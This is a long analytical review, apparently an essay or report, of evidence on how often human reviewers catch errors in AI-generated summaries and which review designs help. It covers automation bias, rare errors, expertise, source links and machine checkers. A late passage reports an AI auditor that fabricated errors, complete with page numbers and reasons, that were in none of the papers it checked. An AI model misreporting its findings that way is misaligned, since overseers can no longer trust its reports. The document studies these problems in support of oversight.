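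The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not especially hard to see. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference could be due to chance.

Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the laboratory readers also knew they were in a study. By a rough calculation, if the radiologists had kept their laboratory sensitivity and only raised their threshold enough to cut false alarms to 20%, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers, well below the 30% they did miss. They may also have searched less thoroughly during routine work, although with only 50 cancers the remaining gap could be chance.

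Lapses of attention are another possible cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most of the misses at 10% to mind wandering. If they are right, asking reviewers to object more readily won't help much, because reviewers who are thinking about something else won't suspect an error in the first place.

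The rarity of each kind of target seems to matter, as well as the rarity of targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise, but the result suggests that a reviewer who often corrects wrong dates could stay alert to dates but miss an invented weapon, because the model has hardly ever invented one.

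### Feedback, and the step from images to text

The low-prevalence effect depends partly on feedback. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the threshold rose more when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues also describe a road-hazard experiment by Song and Wolfe in which the effect appeared only when people received feedback.

The effect can reverse in tasks where people sort items into categories. As one category becomes rarer and nobody corrects their choices, people start to include borderline cases they would previously have left out. A reviewer who almost never sees a serious fabrication might likewise start objecting to harmless wording, and so make more corrections without catching more serious errors.

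Reviewers of summaries rarely get feedback on everything they approve, so laboratory results may overstate the effect for them. The radiologists at the urban hospital did not learn straight away whether each reading was right either, yet they missed 30% of the cancers. They already knew from long experience that cancer is rare. Reviewers can learn from their own queries that fabrications are rare too. If they question "armed" and rifles are mentioned on page 31 of the log, they find out that the query was needless, but if they approve a false statement, they usually hear nothing. When errors are rare, most of the feedback they get will therefore discourage them from querying.

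All of these experiments used gauges or images, so applying their results to text takes some inference. A tumour is visible in the image, but a reviewer has to search the log to find out that "armed" is false, so stopping the search early may do more harm in a review of text.

### How rare errors are in generated notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, measured how often a language model made errors in clinical notes. They ran each of 18 versions of a note-writing system on 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, which produced 450 notes. Fifty doctors took part in the review. For each note, two of them checked every sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

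The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%). They rated 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Of the 191, 82 were outright fabrications, and most of the others were errors of negation or context. The notes also left out relevant content from 3.45% of the transcript sentences, and the doctors rated 17% of those omissions as major.

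A reviewer reading such notes sentence by sentence reads about 67 sound sentences for every hallucinated one. The doctors who produced the 1.47% figure were in the same position, so they probably missed some errors too. If each doctor had independently caught 60% of the hallucinations, the two together would have found 84% of them, and the true rate would be about 1.75%.

Errors sound rarer when counted per sentence than per note, because the notes averaged 29 sentences. If the hallucinations had been spread at random, about 35% of the notes would have contained at least one. The real share was probably lower because the errors clustered. One version, which first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in 25 notes. At most 19% of the notes could have contained any of the 84 major hallucinations. One of the better versions produced one major hallucination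 in 25 notes, or 4%.

Planted-error studies use a much higher share of faulty documents. Four of the 18 message drafts (22%) contained an error, as did about half of the *MEDEC* texts and half of the radiology reports. Most of those studies planted errors that were meant to matter, so the fairest comparison is with the share of notes that contain a major hallucination, which is between 4% and 19% in these figures. The gap is wider for reviewers who check one statement at a time, because nearly 99% of the sentences they read are sound.

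This difference probably makes the catch rates in planted-error studies too high. People object less readily when errors are rare, so the same reviewers would probably catch fewer of the same errors at work. The bias should be strongest in *MEDEC* and the radiology experiment, where readers knew they were looking for errors. It may be small in the message experiment, because 18 drafts gave the physicians little chance to learn how common errors were. Other features of these studies can make catch rates too low. For example, the people who hid flaws for OpenAI's readers chose ones that were hard to find, so the catch rate in practice might not be even lower than the low rate in that study.

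### Do more errors get through when the model improves?

Suppose that 5% of a model's summaries contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones. The share of all summaries that still contain an error after review is

5% × 40% = 2.0%

The organisation then adopts a better model that makes errors in only 1% of summaries. Its reviewers grow less watchful and catch only 30% of the faulty ones, so the share becomes

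1% × 70% = 0.7%

Reviewers now catch half as large a share of the errors as before, yet passed errors have fallen by about two thirds.

More generally, let *p* be the original error prevalence, *m* the original miss rate and *m′* the miss rate after prevalence falls to a fifth of *p*. Errors that get past reviewers change from *p* × *m* to (*p* / 5) × *m′*, so they increase only if *m′* is more than five times *m*. This can't happen if *m* is 20% or more, because a miss rate can't exceed 100%. The table shows how high the miss rate would have to rise to cancel out the gain in accuracy.

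| Miss rate with the old model | Passed errors when 5% of summaries are wrong | Miss rate at which the new model, with 1% wrong, passes as many |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.0% | Impossible, even with no review |
| 20% | 1.0% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 25% |

Most of the reviewers in the experiments missed far more than 20%. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and OpenAI's unaided readers missed 73% of the hidden flaws. With reviewers like these, switching to a model five times as accurate would let fewer errors through per summary even if nobody reviewed its work. Organisations with excellent reviewers could let more through. If a team missed 10% of errors with the old model and 60% with the new one, its rate of passed errors would rise from 0.5% to 0.6%.

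In the search experiments, the miss rate rose much less than prevalence fell, so people missed fewer targets overall. In Wolfe and colleagues' first experiment, targets became 50 times rarer and the miss rate rose about fourfold, so missed targets fell from 3.5% of all images to 0.3%. For the radiologists, missed cancers fell from 6% of cases to 0.3%.

The baggage game comes closer to an exception. If an item appears in 1% of bags and players miss it 8% of the time, it gets through in 0.08% of bags. If an item appears in 0.15% of bags and players miss it 73% of the time, it gets through in 0.11%. The two frequencies are boundary values, and the items differed in more than rarity, so the comparison shows only that a rarer item can get through in more bags when people start out very good at spotting something.

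### How total harm can still grow

An error rate per summary says nothing about how many summaries people use or what happens when an error gets through. The total harm is

harm = number of summaries × error prevalence × miss rate × average harm of a passed error

In the example, reviewers would miss 20 errors in 1,000 summaries from the old model and 7 in 1,000 from the new one. But an organisation that finds a model reliable is likely to use it more. If the organisation produces more than about 2,860 summaries with the new model in the time it used to produce 1,000, reviewers would miss more than 20 errors, and at 5,000 summaries they would miss 35.

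Dropping another check can have the same effect even if the number of summaries doesn't change. Suppose an analyst used to compare every approved summary with its source and caught three quarters of the errors that the first reviewer had missed. Only 5 of the original 20 would have reached anyone who acted on them. If the organisation drops the analyst's check because the model has improved, 7 will. Each missed error may also do more harm if the people who receive the summaries have stopped asking for the source.

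Reviewers found 30 faulty summaries in every 1,000 with the old model and find 3 with the new one. As with the physicians' reports in the Stanford trial, the number of errors found doesn't show how many got through. A manager could still easily take the drop as proof that review is no longer needed and cut it back.

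## Do expertise and training protect reviewers?

Experiments with doctors and military cadets suggest that expertise helps people resist wrong advice from machines, but there is much less evidence that training in AI helps.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues also compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. They asked 27 radiologists to give each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

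| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the very experienced radiologists correctly judged only 45.5% of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion. They had worked for more than 15 years on average. There were only five of them, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 34% to 57%. The interval for the inexperienced group is about 10% to 29%, so experience probably did help.

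When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups scored almost the same, so a hospital that assessed its radiologists only on those cases could not tell which of them were likely to catch the AI's errors.

Inexperienced radiologists had some reason to defer to the AI system, since they rated its accuracy a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a median of 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. They were also the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category.

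These figures compare radiologists' performance when the AI was wrong with their performance when it was right, so part of each drop may come from losing correct help rather than from being misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study that avoids this problem. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors, but it suggests that when an AI leaves something out, professionals can miss it even if they would have found it on their own.

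### Seeing the AI's answer first

Doctors resisted wrong AI advice better than lay people did in a study of skin disease diagnosis. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with several kinds of AI help, including explanations written by a language model. For lay people, these explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong.

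The lay people only had to say whether a mole was cancerous, while the physicians had to list possible diagnoses, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect the different tasks. Medical students, who did the same task as the physicians, are a fairer comparison. They deferred to wrong advice more often than the experienced doctors did.

Xu's explanation is that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a novice uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. This fits Zewe's report, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that the people who deferred most to AI were those who did worst without it.

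If Xu is right, the protection should weaken when clinicians see the AI's answer before forming a view, and it did. People who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more, and among physicians the effect was particularly strong when the recommendation came with a language model's explanation. Columbia DBMI doesn't report how large the effect was. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, listed by Stanford University, the researchers claim only that seeing the AI's recommendation first may strengthen anchoring, the pull of a first answer on later judgement.

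Reviewers usually read the AI's summary before forming their own judgement. Results from people who form a judgement before seeing the AI's output may therefore overstate how well experts resist errors in a summary.

### Doctors trained to use AI

Training might protect people differently, by teaching them to expect errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

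Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. They intended the errors to be subtle but clinically significant, and ones that trained doctors should be able to identify, according to the trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

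Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the reasoning on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participating physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

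Only half of the cases had planted errors, so these averages don't show the errors' full effect. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the 14.4-point gap in correct diagnoses becomes about 29 points on the three with errors. Physicians would then have put the right diagnosis first in roughly 62% of those.

Even that is not a catch rate, because some physicians never saw the errors. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If they consulted it for every case and were as able as the other participants, those who saw the errors would have diagnosed only about half of the faulty cases correctly.

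Because the control group received correct advice, some of the 14-point gap could reflect the loss of that help rather than harm from wrong advice, as in the mammography experiment. Other studies suggest that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below its baseline. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 50 physicians in which access to GPT-4 raised diagnostic scores only from 74% to 76%, although the model alone scored 92%. If good advice helps that little, wrong advice probably caused most of the gap in the Pakistani trial.

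The trial can't show whether the AI course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. The trial does show that physicians can still make many errors after 20 hours of training.

A follow-up trial suggests that trained physicians could have caught more than they did. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training again worked through six cases, three with flawed recommendations. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone. The ratings may have helped them see where to apply knowledge they already had, or they may have just trusted the ratings.

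All of these experiments test advice that experts can check against what they already know. The mammogram was on the screen and the symptoms were in the written case, so readers needed expertise to interpret the evidence but didn't have to look for it. In the surveillance example, by contrast, an officer has to read the log to check the statement that two men were armed, because nothing the officer knows about weapons or pickups conflicts with it. These experiments don't measure how often experts check a summary against its source.

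Training people to check sources is probably more relevant than teaching them about AI in general, but it doesn't prevent every error. Alimardani had trained his law students to verify AI output, and they still cited real sources for claims those sources didn't support.

### West Point cadets and target identification

Kahn and colleagues believe their study provides the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from a 2022 experiment by Horowitz and Kahn. Those 702 people were all aged 25 or younger and had some university education. The full 2022 experiment covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, France, Japan, China and Russia.

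Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then judged ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or completely hidden. After most answers, they received a recommendation that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

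In the five easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 20 of 516 rounds with AI advice (3.9%), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include rounds in which the AI was right, so the percentages understate the effect of wrong advice. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%), adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI.

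Subtracting these rates from 100% doesn't give a catch rate. Participants who had already chosen the AI's wrong answer had no reason to switch, so the analysis seems to count them as having resisted bad advice.

Allowing for this makes the cadets' advantage larger. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, about the same as tossing a coin. If people's first answers in the test were about as accurate, cadets abandoned about 11% of their right answers for wrong ones (8.3% ÷ 77%), and the public about 35%. These figures are rough because the time limit probably made first answers in the test less accurate than in practice.

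### Why the cadets did better

The simplest explanation is skill at the task. Someone who has recognised the tail has more reason to stick to an answer when an adviser disagrees than someone who is guessing. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice pictures measure skill only crudely, so the adjustment may have removed only part of skill's effect.

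The researchers suggest that West Point's training made the difference. Cadets study warfighting, decision-making and the responsible use of AI, and expect to rely on such systems in combat. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove this. The groups also differed in other ways: 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public, and the two surveys took place three years apart, while chatbots were becoming common.

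Knowledge of AI explains less than one might expect. Cadets scored higher on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, but in the analysis a person's score did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues compare the pattern of over-reliance in the nine-country experiment to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If the comparison holds, a short introduction to AI could make some reviewers rely on it more, at least at first.

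Cadets also changed more of their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) than when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6%). The public changed about 11.5% either way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. Similarly, *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

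Kahn and colleagues count trusting a well-tested system more as good calibration, which makes sense in ordinary life. It did not help the cadets here, because the researchers assigned the descriptions without regard to whether the advice was right. A reviewer who hears that a summarising tool has passed extensive tests might likewise accept more of its claims, including false ones.

The cadets were more likely than the public to see beneficial uses for AI and to find it exciting. But on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

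The experiment is less informative about whether cadets reject good advice too often. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds and the public did so in 45.1%. If the AI was right in about half of those rounds, both groups kept their first answer in roughly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. Many of those first answers must have been right already, so keeping them did not show distrust.

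The task also leaves out much of what makes a target package hard to review. Cadets had no document to verify, since in the easier rounds all the evidence was in one picture and a short guide. They always answered before seeing the advice, which probably protected them. The design gave them no chance to make an error of omission, such as failing to ask about a gap in surveillance. Mistakes caused no casualties, and the participants were cadets of about 22 rather than officers with the authority to approve strikes. The 8.3% therefore does not estimate how often an approver would miss a fabrication.

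### Soldiers using a language model to analyse reports

A German trial came closer to real intelligence work by giving soldiers a large set of documents. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested deepCOM, a tool that answers questions about a collection of texts, summarises each text and tags names, places and dates. When they released an early version of the paper in 2024, they knew of no previous experiment on the value of AI in intelligence analysis.

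The 29 soldiers, aged 20 to 33, had 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Only about a third of the articles were directly useful. The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer a commander's questions, citing at least one source for each answer, and 5 more to judge how likely various statements were. Fourteen had the AI functions, and the other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced analysts, who took an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes without AI, provided the answers used for scoring.

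Soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average, compared with 11.5 for those without. Their estimates of likelihood were also somewhat closer to the experts'. The advantage was clearest for questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the area, but the researchers found no significant benefit for questions that needed a longer argument. Soldiers with AI were no more confident in their judgements than the others.

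The trial measured how much the tool helped but not how often soldiers caught its mistakes, although it could have measured both. Two of the questions were trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed, and the other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without poison gas. The correct answer to both was "none", but the tool got both wrong because it always found some passage that seemed to fit the question.

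Nitzl and colleagues don't report how many soldiers repeated the tool's wrong answers. The group with AI outscored the other group on every question except one, so it must have done better on at least one of the traps. Some soldiers therefore either rejected the tool's wrong answer or never saw it. Counting how many wrong answers each soldier saw and how many they then repeated would give a catch rate for people working with real documents.

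The tool's summaries also show how reducing fabrications can lead to omissions. In earlier tests, deepCOM rewrote texts in its own words and added facts from the model's training, so the developers made it shorten sentences mainly by leaving parts out. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the original sentence reports that an air strike on a small rebel-held town at around 7 a.m. released an unidentified gas. The summary keeps the strike, the town's name and the gas, but drops the time and the fact that rebels held the town. A soldier who read only that summary could not have answered one of the commander's questions, which was who controlled the area.

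### What an expert can catch without the source

If the surveillance summary had claimed that the two men carried four howitzers into the eastern building, any artillery officer would have rejected the claim without opening the log, because two men can't carry a howitzer. But an officer would have no such reason to reject the claim that the men were "armed". An experienced officer may even find it more believable than a novice would, because men who deliver crates to a military site often are armed.

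A simple calculation shows how this limits the value of expertise. Let *q* be the share of fabrications that conflict with what an expert in the field would know, *e* the chance that a particular reader recognises one of these, and *c* the chance that the reader finds any other fabrication by checking the source. Then

catch rate = *q* × *e* + (1 − *q*) × *c*

The table assumes that an expert recognises 90% of the implausible fabrications, a novice recognises 40%, and both find 20% of the rest. These values are invented to illustrate the pattern.

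| Share of fabrications that are implausible to an expert | Expert's catch rate | Novice's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 32% |
| 30% | 41% | 26% |
| 10% | 27% | 22% |

Experts' advantage shrinks from 30 percentage points to 5 as the fabrications become more plausible. If better models make fewer absurd errors but still invent ordinary details, organisations will gain less from assigning senior people to review, unless those people also check the source more.

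Experts may be better at checking. They know which claims would change a decision and can verify those first. They may also know what a complete record should contain. An officer used to aerial surveillance might ask whether cloud had interrupted the view, even though the summary doesn't mention it. The experiments with doctors and cadets didn't test these skills, so experts may find more than the 20% assumed for both experts and novices.

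But experts get these benefits only if they check the record. The doctors who rated GPT-4's summaries did so when they found the invented reason for a patient's higher dose.

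## Which changes to the review raise the catch rate?

Even an experienced reviewer has to open the log to catch the word "armed" in the surveillance summary. An organisation can make this check quicker or harder to skip, make its reviewers more suspicious, or add a second reader. Few researchers have tested these changes by counting how many planted errors people catch in a summary, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks.

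### Linking each claim to its source

Links from a summary to its source save the reviewer from searching. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) had GPT-4 summarise medical notes and match each phrase of a summary to a passage in the original note. When a reader points at a phrase, the software highlights the matching passage.

Twenty people, most of them recruited through a patient advisory council, answered questions about summaries containing real GPT-4 errors. They answered 28 of 40 questions correctly with links (70%) and 5 of 40 without (12.5%). They took an average of 1.8 minutes per question with links and 2.9 without. Their confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so people without links seem to have had little idea how often they were wrong.

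Links had a larger effect than any other change in this section, but the task made errors easier to find than in an ordinary review. Each question was about a point on which the summary and the note disagreed, so readers didn't have to work out which claims to check. The notes were also only about 300 words long. Links should save more time in a forty-page log, though it may also be harder for software to pick the right passage there.

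A wrong link can make a fabrication look supported. When experts checked 159 links, they found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong, mostly because the summary contained a hallucination. A link from "armed" to the 06:40 entry would expose the error, but a link to an entry about other men with rifles would hide it. Links from the summary also can't reveal an omission. The software can highlight every passage the summary draws on, which would leave the entry about cloud unmarked, but the experiment didn't test whether this helps people spot omissions.

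Readers also have to use the links. In the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, Kim and colleagues found that people opened a link only 26% of the time when links were available. Those who did spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes instead of 1.08). Pointing at a phrase takes less effort than opening a web page, which may be one reason links helped more with the medical notes.

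*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports a pilot in which physicians who relied on linked summaries of heart failure patients' records often reviewed the records faster without losing accuracy. This result doesn't show how many errors in the summaries they would have caught.

When a summary draws on many documents, their arrangement also matters. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people summaries that each covered 60 news articles. The software split each summary into claims, linked them to evidence, and labelled each claim supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. Arranging the articles by their relation to the summary, instead of in a list, raised the average score on ten tasks from 6.33 to 8.61 and cut the time from about 12 minutes to 8.

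Most of that gain came from finding topics and relevant articles. The arrangement made no significant difference when people had to identify a claim that no article supported, which is the task closest to catching a fabrication. Every version of the software showed the labels, so the study doesn't show how much they helped or whether people would notice a wrong one.

### Requiring a claim-by-claim check

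An organisation could give reviewers a list of the summary's claims and require them to judge each one and cite the passage that supports it. People seem to do better at looking up specific claims than at searching generally for errors. For example, a reviewer asked to copy out the passage showing that the men were armed would find that there isn't one.

No published experiment appears to have compared people's catch rates with and without such a requirement, but Fox and colleagues tested a similar idea on AI judges looking for omissions. Their best ordinary note-scoring judge flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, so it could barely tell them apart. A model that listed the facts in the transcript and checked each one against the note flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete ones. The researchers attribute about a third of the improvement to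 having a list and the rest to giving a separate verdict on every fact.

People may gain less, since they don't seem to share the models' weakness with omissions. But the result is a reason to require an answer for each claim instead of just displaying a list.

The list also has to contain the right claims. In the diabetes summary, the doctor had raised the dose and only the reason was invented, so a list that left out the reason would hide the error. To find what the summary omits, reviewers need a second list, drawn from the source. Checking every claim is also slow, and reviewers who are short of time may tick off claims without checking them.

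### Forming a judgement before reading the summary

People who have already reached their own conclusion can compare the AI's answer with it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. In two experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect help affected their judgements, particularly when they saw it before making their own.

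When the AI is usually right, deciding before seeing its answer may bring no benefit. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to see a GPT-4 system's opinion either before or after they diagnosed written cases. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher. Deciding first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, but that difference could also be due to chance.

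The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group. The trial therefore shows how much deciding first may lower scores when the advice is good, but not how well it protects people from bad advice.

The study also found a problem with asking an AI for a second opinion. Physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced its analysis anyway. If a reviewer tells a model that the men look armed and then asks for its view, its agreement may be only weak evidence that they are.

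To form a judgement independent of the summary, a reviewer has to read the source, which uses up much of the time the summary was supposed to save. A quicker version would be to write down the important questions before opening the summary. An approver might ask whether the men were armed and whether anyone had watched the site throughout, then look up both answers in the log. Nobody appears to have measured whether this helps.

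### Warnings and confidence ratings

Warning reviewers that the AI makes mistakes should make them more willing to object. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of people who received information about AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of people who received no such information. These figures are not catch rates, because the answers depended on memory and someone who noticed only one error in the whole session could truthfully report noticing errors.

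General warnings are limited because they don't tell the reader where to look. People in the gauge experiments missed many failures despite being warned, and physicians trained in AI still made many errors when given flawed recommendations.

Confidence ratings can direct attention to particular answers, but people interpret them differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight AI users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

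In the same researchers' experiment, 5,151 American adults each rated one example of a chatbot's answer. Confidence ratings and source labels had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy the answer seemed, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether anyone checked more carefully. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers.

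The best evidence for ratings comes from the traffic-light trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of the benefit came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points. These physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

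If all three of the models behind a rating accept the same plausible error, the physician gets a green light for it.

### Machine checkers

Machine checkers can point people to errors they would otherwise miss. OpenAI's readers found 27% of hidden flaws without machine criticisms and 45% with them. In *CARE*, three clinicians removed or rewrote 47% of hallucinated sentences without flags and 56% with them.

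*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) shows that a model's suggestions can help even researchers compiling an answer key find more errors. The researchers had a model propose as many candidate errors as it could, then decided for themselves which were real. The number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so the original list had covered at most 76% of the final one. They read carefully and expected many of the suggestions to be wrong, and a busy reviewer may not sort them as well.

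Checking false flags also takes time. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared a checker with one physician's labels on 100 AI-drafted messages. The checker found 29% of the labelled errors on its own and 58% when it was also given clinicians' replies to similar messages. Even then, 56% of its flags did not match the physician's labels, though a flag counted as a match only if it named the same detailed type of error. The researchers did not test whether physicians caught more errors with the flags.

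The bigger danger is that people stop looking where the checker raises no flag. When an AI left cancers unmarked, British mammogram readers found far fewer of them than when they worked without the AI. No experiment appears to have measured whether flags make people miss more of the unflagged errors in a summary.

To estimate how much a checker could help, suppose a reviewer working alone catches a third of errors and, with the checker, accepts every correct flag.

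| Errors the checker flags | Catch rate if the reviewer still finds a third of the others | Catch rate if the reviewer finds only 5% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 53% | 33% |
| 58% | 72% | 60% |

With the weaker checker, a reviewer who nearly stops searching does no better than one with no checker. Hiding the flags until the reviewer finishes a first pass might prevent this, though the review would take longer.

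The absence of a flag is especially weak evidence that a summary has left nothing out. Suppose 20% of notes omit something important. The best AI judge that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 36.9% of those notes and 6.2% of complete ones, so about 14% of the notes it didn't flag would still have an omission. With the ordinary judge that flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete ones, the figure would be almost 20%, nearly the same as among all notes.

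An AI checker can also fail while appearing to work. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 50% of the errors when given one paper at a time, 60% in small batches and 2.8% in large ones. In the large batches it reported errors that were in none of the papers, such as "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers and reasons for them.

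The single-document figure comes from only two papers, in which the model found 3 of 6 errors. Batch size may not explain the collapse, because each large batch contained eight papers, only one more than a small batch in which the model had found 15 of 21 errors. The model may instead have failed to open the papers, which it had to fetch from web addresses. But a reviewer who received the invented findings would face the same problem whatever the cause. Software can reject such findings by searching the source for the quoted words, though this doesn't recover the errors the model missed.

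### Planting known errors

An organisation can slip summaries with known errors into reviewers' normal work and count how many of the errors they catch. This measures the catch rate under real conditions, as researchers did when they added old mammograms to radiologists' routine cases. It may also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common. If 1% of summaries contain an error, planting errors in another 4% raises the share to 5%.

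No published experiment appears to have tested whether giving reviewers feedback on planted errors raises the catch rate for AI summaries. The closest evidence is a mammogram experiment in which people who were falsely told that they were missing many cancers went on to miss fewer but raised more false alarms. Accurate feedback might have a similar effect on reviewers who really are missing many errors.

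Planted errors have to resemble the model's own mistakes. Schmidtová and colleagues used obvious errors to identify careless annotators, which works for screening but doesn't show whether a careful reader would catch a plausible fabrication. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the kind of error being planted. In the papers that Parekh and colleagues altered, "dolphin choir" made up 37 of the 60 absurd insertions in the scored set, so a reviewer who had seen it twice would know to look for it.

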